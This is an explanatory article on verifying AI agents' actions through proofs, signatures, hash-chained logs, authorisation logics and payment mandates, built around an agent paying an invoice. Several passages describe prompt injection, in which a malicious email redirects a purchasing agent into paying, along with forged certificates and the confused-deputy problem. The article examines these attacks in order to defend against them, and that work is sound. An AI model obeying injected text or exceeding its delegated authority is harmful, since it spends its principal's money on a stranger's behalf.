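# Proof-carrying and verifiable governance of AI: what verification can and cannot establish

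## What a check can be asked to show

Proposals for proof-carrying and verifiable governance of AI aim to control AI systems that act on someone's behalf. They share the idea that an action should count as acceptable only if it comes with evidence that another party can check. The evidence might be a mathematical proof, a signed approval, a computer chip's record of which program ran, or an auditor's report. Most of the underlying techniques come from computer security and are decades old. Researchers and companies are now adapting them to AI agents.

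An *AI agent* is an AI model that acts through tools such as payments, email or code execution. The model itself only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a *tool call*, a short structured request that names the tool and gives its inputs, and ordinary software carries out the request. The agent's *principal* is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts.

Suppose a firm's purchasing agent may pay invoices of up to 2,000 euros and is about to pay one for 1,800. The firm has written the limit into the agent's instructions, but *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) stresses that instructions are only text, and text cannot force an agent to obey it. The agent may make a mistake, or a malicious email may redirect it. If another company supplies the agent, it may favour that company's products. Having a person approve every payment would defeat much of the purpose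 of using an agent, and training the model to behave well makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it. The firm therefore has reason to check the payment itself, and what the check is supposed to show then matters a good deal.

Suppose the payment goes through and the firm keeps a file on it, with the agent's request, the approval and the bank's confirmation. Somebody looks through the file and reports that it checks out. That could mean any of six things:

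- **Authentic:** the record comes from whoever it names as its issuer.
- **Intact:** nobody has altered it since.
- **Complete:** nothing that belongs in it is missing.
- **Authorised:** someone entitled to permit the payment permitted it.
- **Compliant:** the payment satisfied the specification that the firm checked it against.
- **Safe:** the payment did not cause the harm that the policy exists to prevent, here the loss of money to fraud or error.

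Only the last is about what became of the firm's money.

### Authentic, intact, complete

A finance manager approves 1,800 euros to a supplier's account. A week later, somebody with access to the database changes the account number on the approval. She did issue the approval, but with a different account number.

The basic tool against this is the *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file that anyone can compute by a public procedure. The common procedure SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and changing one digit of the account number produces a completely different result. Anyone who kept the old hash can compute the file's hash again and see that the two differ. But a hash doesn't show who computed it. Abak (2026), whose *AIREP* is a protocol for recording the decisions of AI systems, points out that an attacker can discard the whole record, write a new one and compute new hashes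 that are consistent with each other.

A *digital signature* shows who signed a file. The signer uses a secret key to compute a number from the file, and anyone can test that number with the matching public key. The American standards body NIST says on its page *Digital Signatures* that a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that the information did not change afterwards. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, which NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* calls non-repudiation. One signature over the whole approval therefore establishes both authenticity and intactness, which is probably why people rarely distinguish them. A signature over only part of the file does not establish both for the whole file. In Abak's format, the field that names the signature method lies outside the signed content, so the protocol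 forbids anyone checking a record from relying on that field.

A valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed. Whoever checks it needs an independent reason to believe that the key belongs to the finance manager and that nobody has stolen it.

It is harder to show that a log is complete. A *log* is a running list of records. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so altering or removing an old entry breaks the link that follows, but deleting the most recent entries breaks no link. If the agent paid the same invoice twice and someone deletes the last entry, the remaining entries are authentic and their links are intact, but the total is wrong by 1,800 euros. Abak's remedy is to have an independent witness sign a statement of the chain's length and latest hash at a certain time, which anyone can later compare with the log. This comparison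 cannot reveal a payment that was never logged, because such a payment leaves no gap in the chain.

### Authorised and compliant

A complete log may record a payment that nobody had the right to approve. For example, the approver may have moved to another department but still have a working key.

An authorised action does not necessarily comply with policy. A *policy* is a written rule about which actions are permitted, such as "Routine purchases from suppliers we know". A *specification* is a policy or requirement written precisely enough for a machine to check. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) gives a specification for an agent releasing new software: the tests have passed, they cover at least 80 per cent of the code, at least two people have approved, no review comments remain open, and a security scan has found no serious vulnerabilities. A program can evaluate each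 condition, and the same inputs always produce the same answer.

Suppose the purchasing firm's specification requires that the amount be at most 2,000 euros and that the payee be on the list of approved suppliers. If the finance director, who is entitled to approve purchases, approves the 1,800-euro payment but the payee is not on the list, the payment is authorised but does not comply. A payment can also comply without being authorised, if it meets both requirements but nobody gave the agent any authority to spend. Establishing one of the six claims therefore does not by itself establish the rest, so each needs its own evidence.

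### Easy to check, hard to find

A program can test the 2,000 euro limit by comparing two numbers, which requires no proof. Proofs become useful when the rule has to hold across cases that the program cannot look up. Suppose the limit includes bank charges, which the firm learns only afterwards, and the bank's terms cap them at 1 per cent of the amount plus 10 euros. A payment of 1,800 euros then comes to at most 1,800 + 18 + 10 = 1,828 euros, which is under the limit. This calculation is a small proof that covers every charge the terms permit. Ciliberto and colleagues ask the agent for this kind of proof before each tool call. It has to show that the payment, including possible fees, stays within the agreed budget in every case that the model of the payment tool allows.

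A *formal proof* is an argument in a formal language in which each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A *checker* is a program that goes through the steps and accepts or rejects the whole argument. Finding the steps may take a long search, but checking them requires no insight. Similarly, suppose a bank statement shows one large payment and you need to work out which of forty open invoices it covered. If someone proposes seven invoices, you can add them up and compare the total with the payment. Without a proposal, there are about a trillion possible selections (2 to the power of 40), and although there are better methods than trying them all, none is as simple as adding seven numbers. It is still unknown whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve (the P versus NP question).

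This asymmetry means that the agent, which nobody has to trust, can search for a proof while a small program checks it. However, some harmless actions fail. A payment within the rules does not run if the agent cannot find a proof, and there may be no proof to find if the model of the payment tool allows for worse behaviour than the real bank's.

The *trusted base* is everything that must work as assumed for an accepted proof or certificate to mean what it is supposed to mean. "Trusted" here means only that the result depends on these things. For the invoice, the trusted base includes the checker, the computer it runs on, the secrecy of the keys, the supplier list, and the absence of any other route by which the agent could reach the bank. It also includes assumptions about cryptography. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026), which proposes certificates for agents' tools, assumes that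 an attacker cannot forge signatures, find two files with the same hash, or compromise the people and organisations that issue the certificates. The last assumption is a strong one for a real firm. In the scheme of Ciliberto and colleagues, the trusted base does not include the agent's honesty, which is the main attraction of the approach.

### A compliant payment of a forged invoice

Now suppose that the approver is the right person, the amount is under the limit, the payee is on the list, and the log is complete, but the invoice is forged. A fraudster sent it in the name of a real supplier, for goods that nobody ordered. Some weeks earlier, the fraudster had asked the firm to update the supplier's bank details, and a clerk had done so. The payment is authorised and compliant, but it goes to the fraudster.

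The firm's record was authentic, in that the request, the approval and the confirmation all came from where they appeared to come from. The invoice did not, and the firm never checked who had issued it. A signature on an approval authenticates only the approval, not the papers the approver was looking at. Requiring the real supplier's signature on the invoice would have helped in this case, but not against a real supplier billing for goods it never delivered. Salfeld-Nebgen's scheme collects signed statements from outside services before an action runs, and he says explicitly that checking them establishes who signed, not whether the stated fact is true.

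Abak distinguishes records of the decision, the delivery of the instruction, the execution, and the observed effect. A record of one is not evidence of the next, so an approval does not show that a payment was made. His protocol lets an outsider compare the hash of the approved action with the hash of the action that the executing system reports, which would expose an approval for 1,800 euros followed by a reported payment of 8,100. But the hashes can still match if the executing system reports falsely.

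The proposals' designers mostly make this point themselves. Gabbay (2026) uses an agent approving an invoice as one example in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, and writes that a certificate does not prove that the policy was wisely chosen. Ciliberto and colleagues hold that a payment recorded within budget does not establish that the service charged nothing extra.

### "Proof-carrying" and "verifiable governance"

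An action is *proof-carrying* when the party that wants to act supplies the evidence, and the party that would bear the consequences only has to check it. The term comes from proof-carrying code, George Necula and Peter Lee's 1990s method for running programs from untrusted sources. Current papers differ in how strictly they use it. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) is at the strict end. It defines compliance as a yes-or-no relation between signed inputs and an AI system's output, which a machine can decide, and treats whether the inputs are genuine and whether the specification is right as separate problems. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) uses "proof" more loosely to mean a structured record of who had authority, who approved and what happened, complete enough for someone to replay the decision later. Its scheme includes a class of actions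 for which the evidence arrives only after the agent has acted. Evidence that arrives afterwards may be very useful to an auditor, but it could not have stopped the 1,800 euros from leaving the account.

*Verifiable governance* has no settled meaning. Broadly, it means that outsiders can check whether someone applied the rules, instead of taking the operator's word for it. In Salfeld-Nebgen's scheme, for instance, a third party can test the signatures behind a decision, run the specification again on the same facts and walk through the log. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) draws a helpful line between verification, which checks whether a system meets a stated requirement, and assessment, which looks at how well it performs and what effects it may have. Beyond that, authors have quite different things in mind:

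- Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are concerned with states. Verification for them is any process by which the members of an agreement assess each other's compliance. They judge that rules on computation in data centres are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort.
- Hartnell and Battaglia (2024), in *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance*, write about organisations that take collective decisions on a blockchain. Several operators calculate, say, the members' voting weights on ordinary computers, and a program on the blockchain accepts the result if three out of five agree. No AI agent need be involved.
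- *Agentic AI Governance in Regulated Industries*, a draft in the document series of the Internet Engineering Task Force, would certify a firm's controls over its agents in eight areas and at three levels of maturity. A firm could presumably hold such a certificate while one of its agents paid a forged invoice.

The word "verified" can therefore apply to a treaty, a vote, a company or a single payment, and what follows from it differs each time. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the claim goes further than the evidence supports. A fragile claim may still be true. The paper is about tests of AI models, but the definition also fits the invoice. An outsider might reproduce every check on the payment and find no fault, but the evidence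 would still not support the conclusion that the payment was safe. This leaves open how far an authentic, intact and complete record of an authorised and compliant action goes towards establishing a safe outcome, and what else must be true to establish it.

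## Proof-carrying code

The *kernel* is the core program of an operating system and can reach all of the computer's memory. Other programs sometimes need to run a little of their own code inside it. A *packet filter*, for example, looks at each packet of data arriving from the network and decides whether a particular application should receive it. Running the filter inside the kernel saves time, because the kernel can discard unneeded packets without involving the application. But anyone might have written the filter, and a faulty or malicious one could overwrite the kernel's own data.

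In the mid-1990s, the kernel could deal with this by interpreting the filter and examining every step as it ran. Alternatively, a tool could insert checks into the filter's code, or the kernel could accept only filters written in a safe programming language. All of these methods slowed the processing of every packet. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed doing the checking once, before the filter runs. Whoever supplies the filter also supplies a proof that it is safe, and the kernel only has to check the proof.

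### From program to proof

Call the party that runs the code the *host* and the party that supplies it the *producer*. The method goes as follows:

1. The host publishes a *safety policy*. It contains a condition that each kind of instruction must meet, the rules that proofs may use, and a *precondition*, which is what the host guarantees about the state of the machine when it starts the code.
2. The producer runs a program called a *verification-condition generator* on the code. Its output is a logical statement, the *verification condition*. If the statement is true, no run of the code can break the policy.
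3. The producer finds a proof of the statement and sends it along with the code.
4. The host runs the generator again on the code it has received, and checks that the proof is a proof of the resulting statement. This stops the producer from proving something easier instead.
5. If the proof is correct, the host runs the code as often as it likes, with no further checks.

Suppose the kernel gives a filter the address *a* where a packet starts and the packet's length *n* in bytes. A simplified version of Necula and Lee's precondition is then:

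*n* ≥ 64, and for every *i*, if 0 ≤ *i* < *n* then readable(*a* + *i*)

An Ethernet packet is at least 64 bytes long. The filter reads the byte at *a* + 8. The generator works backwards from the last instruction and, for each read, adds the requirement that the address be readable. The verification condition for this filter is that the precondition implies readable(*a* + 8). The proof is that 0 ≤ 8 < 64 ≤ *n*, so the precondition applies with *i* = 8.

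Now suppose the byte that the filter has just read is a number *k*, giving the place in the packet to look next, and the filter goes on to read *a* + *k*. A byte can hold any value from 0 to 255. The condition now requires *a* + *k* to be readable for all of them, which is false if the packet has 64 bytes and *k* is 200. There is no proof, so the host rejects the filter, even if no such packet would ever have arrived. The programmer can repair it by adding a comparison, so that the filter stops if *k* ≥ *n*. The generator turns the comparison into an assumption, and the condition for the second read becomes:

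for every *k* from 0 to 255, if *k* < *n* then readable(*a* + *k*)

This follows from the precondition. The repaired filter does make one check each time it runs, but only because its author needed one there.

The proof rules have to match the machine's arithmetic, which differs slightly from ordinary arithmetic because the processor's 64-bit registers wrap around when a sum gets too large. Under one of Necula and Lee's rules, adding a number and then subtracting it gives back the original value, but only if the original was a valid register value. Without that condition, the rule would be false, and a producer might be able to use it to prove something false about a program.

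The proof that the method is sound uses an *abstract machine*, a model of the processor that gets stuck whenever the code attempts a forbidden read or write. According to the safety theorem, if the verification condition has a proof and the code starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, the abstract machine never gets stuck. The real processor doesn't check reads and writes in this way, but it behaves the same on such code because the checks would never have failed.

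Finding the proofs is the hard part. No procedure can settle every question of this kind about every program (Rice's theorem is the best-known result), though the producer can often add a run-time check, as above, to make the proof easy. Loops are harder because each one needs an *invariant*, a statement that remains true on every pass through the loop. Necula and Lee had to write theirs by hand.

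The host doesn't need a signature on the code. If someone alters the code in transit, its verification condition will almost certainly change and the proof will no longer match it. If the proof still matches, the altered code is safe too. Necula and Lee concede that a signature would probably be quicker to check, but point out that anyone can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one.

### The packet-filter experiment

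Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand in the assembly language of the DEC Alpha processor and tested them on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. (IP, ARP and TCP are network protocols.)

| Packets that the filter accepts | Instructions | Size of code with proof (bytes) | Time to check the proof (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
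| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. The theorem prover, which its developers call a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find each proof, thousands of times as long as checking it took. These times exclude cases where the prover got stuck and a programmer had to supply a missing arithmetic fact.

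Once running, the filters were about ten times as fast as equivalent ones for the BSD Packet Filter, the standard interpreter, and about 25 per cent faster than filters with inserted checks. This speed soon made up for the time spent checking the proof. For the TCP filter, that took 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, 10,500 compared with a filter in the safe language Modula-3, and 28,000 compared with a filter with inserted checks. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so 28,000 packets took under half a minute.

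The tenfold gain comes mostly from not having to interpret the code. The 25 per cent is a better guide to how much run-time checks slow a program, because both sides used the same hand-written code, although the version with inserted checks followed a looser rule about which memory it could read. These programs were very small and had no loops. A 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop was also certified. Its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check, and the routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version.

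The proofs established that a filter reads only the packet and a small scratch area, writes only to the scratch area, and leaves certain reserved registers alone. The policy also allowed only forward jumps, so every filter had to finish. It did not restrict which packets a filter accepted, so a filter that accepted every packet, or none, or those for the wrong port, could have carried an equally valid proof. The proofs also showed nothing about the honesty of the filters' authors, since the method was meant to remove the need to trust them.

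Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, reused the same checker on a function that sums a list of numbers. The proof shows that the function reads only valid addresses and that, if it finishes, it returns an integer, but not that the integer is the correct total.

The policy could have been stricter. In a later textbook chapter, Necula considers a program that may read local files and may send data over the network, but may not send anything once it has read a file. The generator records the calls along each path through the code and attaches to every "send" the condition that no "read" came before it. Necula calls this a conservative way to prevent leaks, since it also forbids sending data unrelated to the files. He argues that proofs could in principle enforce any policy that an interpreter could enforce by checking the program as it runs. Somebody still has to write the policy, and the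 proof covers only what the policy contains.

### What the host still has to trust

Necula's 1997 paper says that the host needs to trust only the checker and the soundness of its own safety policy. The checker in the original system was about five pages of C, but the soundness of the policy depends on several other parts. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, lists four places where a bug could undermine the guarantee: the generator, which produces the statement to be proved; the logical axioms; the checker; and the *typing rules*, which describe how a programming language lays out its data in memory. If the generator has a bug, the producer may correctly prove, and the host correctly check, the wrong statement. In one later implementation, the generator alone ran to 23,000 lines of C. Hamid, Shao and colleagues (2002), in *A Syntactic Approach to Foundational Proof-Carrying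 Code*, report that other researchers had found a serious bug in the typing rules of Special J, a proof-carrying system for Java, which would have undermined the whole system.

Appel's answer was to remove the generator and the typing rules from the trusted base. In *foundational* proof-carrying code, the host defines in ordinary logic what each machine instruction does, as a relation between the state of the machine before and after. For an instruction that reads memory, the relation holds only if the address is readable, which might mean that it lies between 0 and 999. After a forbidden read there is therefore no next state. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next one:

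safe(*s*) means: for every *s′* reachable from *s*, there is an *s″* such that *s′* → *s″*

The producer has to prove this from the axioms of logic and arithmetic. If the proof relies on typing rules, the producer must prove those as well.

In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) built a proof-carrying code system for the Sparc processor with a trusted base of under 2,700 lines. By their count, the trusted base is 36,000 lines in Special J and between 50,000 and 200,000 in several ordinary Java systems. The specification makes up more than two thirds of their own trusted base (1,865 lines), and 1,005 of those lines describe what Sparc instructions do. For them, the most important question about the link to the real world is whether the proved theorem is meaningful, since an accurate checker is no help if it checks the wrong theorem.

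Foundational proofs allow a smaller trusted base but are much harder to build, and Hamid and colleagues developed their own approach largely to make them easier. In his textbook chapter, Necula defends a larger and somewhat less trustworthy verifier, arguing that it requires less of the producer and has handled very large programs. Under either design, the host must also meet the conditions that the proof assumes, a problem that *Models for Security Policies in Proof-Carrying Code* addresses. In the packet example, if the kernel supplies the wrong length *n*, the proof is still valid but the filter may read memory that it shouldn't.

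Small checkers can have bugs too, as recent work on Linux shows. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel after a built-in analysis has found them safe, but the analysis rejects some safe ones. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two pieces of data, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up *u* bytes and the second at most 800 − *u*, so together they always fit. The kernel's analysis rejects the program because it tracks the range of each number separately. It calculates that the second piece starts between 0 and 800 and is between 0 and 800 bytes long, so it might end at 1,600. Two recent projects let the kernel accept a proof from outside in such cases. For this program, a proof of 33 steps and 852 bytes shows that the data ends at or before 800.

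The checker for these proofs was about 5,000 lines of C, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. Some of its rules were mathematically false, and for some steps it accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied. They showed that an attacker could get the kernel to accept a forged certificate for an unsafe program. Their replacement, Keel, is faster and comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid certificates. But its trusted base still includes the C compiler and the part of the kernel that writes the statement to be proved, so Appel's worry about the generator still applies 25 years later.

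### From code to actions

Several proposals for AI agents borrow this design. Ciliberto and colleagues say their contracts build on proof-carrying code, and Gabbay describes his certificates as a cryptographic analogue of it. The agent acts as the producer, and the firm that bears the consequences of the payment acts as the host.

With AI systems, as with ordinary code, a host can accept a correct proof without knowing whether a compiler, a person or a language model wrote it. A malicious email that takes over the purchasing agent does not make a false statement provable. Necula and Lee thought the difficulty of producing proofs automatically was among the most serious obstacles to wide use of their method. This is now less of an obstacle because AI systems can write many such proofs.

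Each check still takes little computation, but the host has to check more often. The kernel checks a filter once and then runs it on millions of packets, whereas each of the firm's payments happens only once and needs its own proof. A few milliseconds of checking hardly matter for a bank transfer. Finding the proof may take much longer, but where the bank's terms cap its charges, as in the earlier example, the proof is a short addition that assumes the bank keeps to its terms.

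The analogy is weaker on that proviso. The host runs exactly the filter that it checked. When the agent asks to pay 1,800 euros, the firm can check the request, but the bank carries it out with software that the firm has never seen. Code also has a formal meaning. A thousand lines of logic were enough to describe a large part of what a Sparc processor does, and the processor's behavior does not change. A proof about a payment needs a model of what the bank can do with the request, and that model can become wrong if the bank changes its charges. Necula and Lee also simplified their model of the processor, leaving out timing and interrupts because they judged them irrelevant to their policy, so the difference is one of degree, though a large one.

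The precondition raises a similar problem. The kernel can guarantee that a packet starts at address *a* because it put the packet there. For an invoice, the corresponding facts are that the account belongs to the supplier and that the goods arrived, and the firm controls neither. Some of these facts may also change between the check and the payment.

With proof-carrying code, a single proof covers every run in advance, because the host has the whole program. Nobody has a comparable proof about a language model's future behaviour. Gabbay notes that proof-carrying code is not a black-box technique, whereas his certificates put no restrictions on how an agent works inside. His approach can therefore be used with any agent, including one whose supplier keeps it secret, but each certificate covers only the action it comes with. To enforce a rule such as "send nothing after reading a file", the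 host must keep its own record of what the agent has already done, because it cannot examine every path through the program in advance.

The argument about tampering fails more completely. It works for kernel code because the policy forbids what the host fears, so any altered program that still passes is harmless. Suppose someone intercepts the request for 1,800 euros and changes the payee to another supplier on the approved list. The amount is still under the limit and the payee is still on the list, so a proof of compliance is as easy to find as before, but the money goes to the wrong company. Necula and Lee could ignore who had sent a filter because its memory safety doesn't depend on the sender. A compliant payment may still be unauthorised, so the firm also needs evidence of who authorised it.

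## Proof of authorisation

Firms usually delegate permission to spend money in several steps. For example, a firm might let its purchasing manager approve invoices of up to 2,000 euros, the manager might let an AI agent handle them, and the agent might then ask to pay an invoice for 1,800 euros. Whoever releases the money needs to know that each step took place and that together they permit this payment. Three genuine signatures don't prove this, because the signed documents might cover different tasks. The manager might have authorised the agent to book travel, not to handle invoices.

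Appel and Felten (1999), in *Proof-Carrying Authentication*, applied the idea behind proof-carrying code to authorisation. The requester sends signed statements and a formal proof that they imply permission, and the party that controls access checks the proof. Bauer, Schneider and Felten (2002), in *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*, built a working version for web pages. They call the method *proof-carrying authorisation*, which is a better name because the requester proves permission and not just identity.

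### "Says" and "speaks for"

A signature on a request doesn't make the request legitimate, so the logic has to record that somebody made a statement without treating the statement as true. The operator *says* does this. "Manager says F" means that the manager is committed to F, which can be a claim, a rule or a request such as "pay 1,800 euros". Two rules govern it:

- If F is true, everybody says F.
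- If A says F, and A says that F implies G, then A says G.

The first rule is an idealisation that lets everybody rely on arithmetic and on facts already established. The second commits people to the consequences of their statements, including consequences they have not noticed.

A can be a person, a firm, a program or a cryptographic key. Keys come first in practice, because signatures are all that a computer can observe. If a signature made with key K on F is valid, then K says F. Getting from the key to its owner takes another operator, *speaks for*:

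A speaks for B means: for every F, if A says F, then B says F

A certificate that a key belongs to the manager is, in this logic, a statement that the key speaks for the manager.

If the agent spoke for the manager, it could do everything the manager may do, including hiring staff. The manager can delegate less by creating a name for a role, such as *manager.purchasing*, and letting the agent speak only for that role. Bauer and colleagues do the same for a university course. The registrar creates the name *registrar.cs101* and signs a statement for each student on the course that the student's key speaks for that name.

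### Deriving the permission to pay

Suppose the firm's payment system releases money only on a proof of "Firm says pay(1,800)". Here pay(1,800) is short for the complete request, with the supplier, the account and the invoice number. The agent starts from three signed statements (lines 1 to 3) and derives the rest:

1. Firm says: for every amount *a*, if *a* ≤ 2,000 and manager.purchasing says pay(*a*), then pay(*a*). This is the firm's rule.
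2. Manager says: agent speaks for manager.purchasing. This is the delegation.
3. Agent says pay(1,800). This is the request.
4. Agent speaks for manager.purchasing. This follows from line 2, because the manager decides who speaks for a name that the manager created.
5. Manager.purchasing says pay(1,800), from lines 3 and 4 and the definition of "speaks for".
6. 1,800 ≤ 2,000, by arithmetic.
7. Firm says: 1,800 ≤ 2,000 and manager.purchasing says pay(1,800). This follows from lines 5 and 6, because everybody says what is true.
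8. Firm says pay(1,800), from lines 1 and 7, because the firm says the consequences of what it says.

The payment system checks the signatures on the first three lines and then checks that each later line follows from earlier ones. For an invoice of 2,100 euros, the inequality in line 6 would be false. If the manager had delegated only a role called manager.travel, the agent could not derive line 5.

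Besides the items listed, a full proof needs a certificate linking each key to its owner, and a reason to believe whoever issued the certificates. In Appel and Felten's example, Alice wants to read a file on Bob's server, and a certification authority, Charlie, vouches for her key. The proof has five premises. Two are signatures, Alice's on the request and Charlie's on the certificate. The other three are assumptions that Bob has entered in his database: that Charlie is trustworthy about keys, that a particular key is Charlie's, and that Alice may read the file. Bob has to tell Alice these assumptions so that she can construct the proof. The proof is 123 words long, and none of it supports Bob's assumptions, which belong to the trusted base, as the firm's rule does in the invoice example.

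Permissions also need a way to end. The manager can write the delegation with an expiry date, as in "if the date is before 31 December, then agent speaks for manager.purchasing", or can make it hold unless the manager has revoked it. In the second case, the payment system needs an up-to-date list of revocations. Appel and Felten point out that issuing these lists more often takes more resources, while issuing them less often lets a withdrawn permission keep working for longer.

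### Who has to find the proof

Some earlier systems used simple logics, so that a server could work out for itself whether a set of signed statements amounted to permission. But supporting a new kind of rule required adding a new rule of inference, which every server had to trust. Appel and Felten chose a logic in which "for every" can range over statements as well as things. This lets an organisation define its own notions, such as a role, and prove how they behave from a common set of basic rules, which takes up 46 lines plus about a dozen for arithmetic. A firm and a bank with different systems could therefore check each other's proofs.

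One drawback is that no general procedure can find every proof in such a logic, so the requester has to supply it. Maffeis, Abadi and colleagues later extended this approach in *Code-Carrying Authorization*, where the requester supplies a program that makes part of the access decision and the server verifies the program as it runs. A second drawback probably matters more to a firm. Appel and Felten concede that in a simpler logic it is easier to prove that somebody *cannot* get access. The derivation above shows that the agent may pay, but not who else may. A firm that wants to know who could empty its account also needs proof of who cannot get access.

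In Bauer and colleagues' running example, a professor has put the answers to an exam online for students on the course, but only after 8 p.m. Alice's browser requests the page and receives a statement it must prove. It then requests the page's access rules from the server, fetches a certificate from the registrar that Alice is on the course until the end of the semester, and assembles the proof. This took 3.2 seconds with nothing stored from earlier visits. A typical visit took about 1 second, compared with 0.05 seconds for an unprotected page, and each further link in a chain of delegations would have added about 0.6 seconds. Bauer and colleagues thought their prover was more than ten times slower than it needed to be. Even the slowest of these times would be acceptable for paying an invoice.

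The client might "prove" the statement by declaring it an axiom, so the server rejects proofs that add axioms. It makes an exception for axioms about signatures and the current time, which it checks itself. As with proof-carrying code, the server also checks that the proof is of the statement it asked for. That statement includes a random number for the session, so the proof can't be reused in another session.

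Within a session, though, Alice can use one proof to read the page as often as she likes. This is harmless for a web page, but it would allow an invoice to be paid twice, because nothing in the eight lines uses up the permission. The payment system has to keep a record of which requests it has already paid.

### Delegation credentials and payment mandates

Current proposals for AI agents keep the chain of signed statements but mostly replace the general logic with a fixed list of checks. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an outside service to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0, the common protocol by which a user lets, say, a calendar service read their bookings with an airline.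 It keeps the existing token that identifies the user (a token is a small piece of signed data) and adds one that describes the agent and a *delegation token*. The user signs the delegation token, which plays the part of line 2. This token refers to the other two, for example by their hashes, states when the permission expires, and can also list what the agent may do.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is specifically for purchases and uses signed permissions called *mandates*. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy the items, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. If the user is present, they see the finished order and sign it. If not, they sign an *open* mandate in advance, which contains limits and the agent's public key, and the agent later signs a *closed* mandate for one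 order. The closed mandate contains a hash of the order as the seller signed it. It also contains a hash of the open mandate, so nobody can pair it with more generous limits. The companies that receive the open and closed mandates check the signatures and check that the order is within the limits. Google added the arrangement for absent users in April 2026, according to *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026).

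AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every language model as a possible attacker because it assumes that nobody can prevent *prompt injection*, in which text that a model reads, such as a malicious email, takes over the model's behaviour. An attacker may still steer the agent to a bad purchase, but the mandate's limits cap the loss.

The cap is less firm when the agent uses one mandate twice. Suppose an open mandate allows 2,000 euros per order, and the agent signs closed mandates under it for two orders of 1,800 euros, each within the limit. AP2 forbids this but makes the agent's own software responsible for preventing it. The payment companies *may* reject the second order but don't have to. Relying on the agent here is odd, because the rest of the design treats it as an attacker. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which the system reserves the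 money against both a per-payment limit and a total limit before issuing a single-use credential. With a total limit of 3,000 euros, the second order would fail. The proposal also starts the chain further back than the user's signature, where AP2 starts. The system first looks up the agent's authority in the organisation's own record of who may approve what, which also governs its human staff.

Kroehl's *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (2026) describes a format much more restrictive than Appel and Felten's general logic. Its finer-grained permissions allow only three kinds of test on a payment: whether a value equals a given one, is on a given list, or lies between two whole numbers. In return, any two checkers must reach the same verdict on the same payment, and each verdict comes with a list of the tests behind it. An agent can pass on its permission to another agent only in a narrower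 form, which can't have a higher spending limit, a longer list of actions or a later expiry date. Kroehl also notes that a favourable verdict doesn't show that conditions which held when the permission was issued still hold when the agent acts.

### What is in use

OAuth is used all over the internet, but most systems for authorising agents are new. Mastercard is further along than most companies. In June 2026 it introduced a product that lets a business issue credentials to its agents, set what they may buy and how much they may spend, and have those limits enforced at payment. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a completed pilot in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services within such limits. It also describes a live purchase of a cup of coffee by a consumer's agent, which used Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's format for recording what a consumer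 has authorised.

Google and Mastercard have given AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is treating both as starting points for specifications that its members still have to develop. Bauer and colleagues' system was a prototype, and South and colleagues' framework is a design.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, hosts a growing number of drafts on the subject. Anyone can submit a draft, so being hosted there gives it no official standing. Each draft lapses after six months and carries a standard notice that it is inappropriate to cite it as anything but work in progress. Kroehl's format is an individual submission of this kind. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu and Xue, 2026), which combines evidence of the user's consent with delegation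 through several agents, is another, as is *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026). Kroehl reports that the format comes from a system in production since March 2026, so a proposal can be in use without IETF endorsement.

An IETF working group adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) and has replaced it with a document of its own. Adoption gives the text more weight, though it is still a draft. The text explains how to apply existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol, which may be why it found support.

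### Authority used for somebody else

In about 1977, customers of the computer company Tymshare could run its compiler, a program that translates other programs. The compiler kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system allowed it to write there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing records were lost. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, explains that the compiler was acting for both Tymshare and the customer and had no way to state whose authority it was using for each file.

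The purchasing agent is in the same position, because it has authority from the manager and reads emails from suppliers and strangers. If an email persuades it to pay an invoice, it signs the request in line 3, and the remaining lines follow. The proof shows that the agent asked for the payment, but not whether it was acting for the manager or the stranger.

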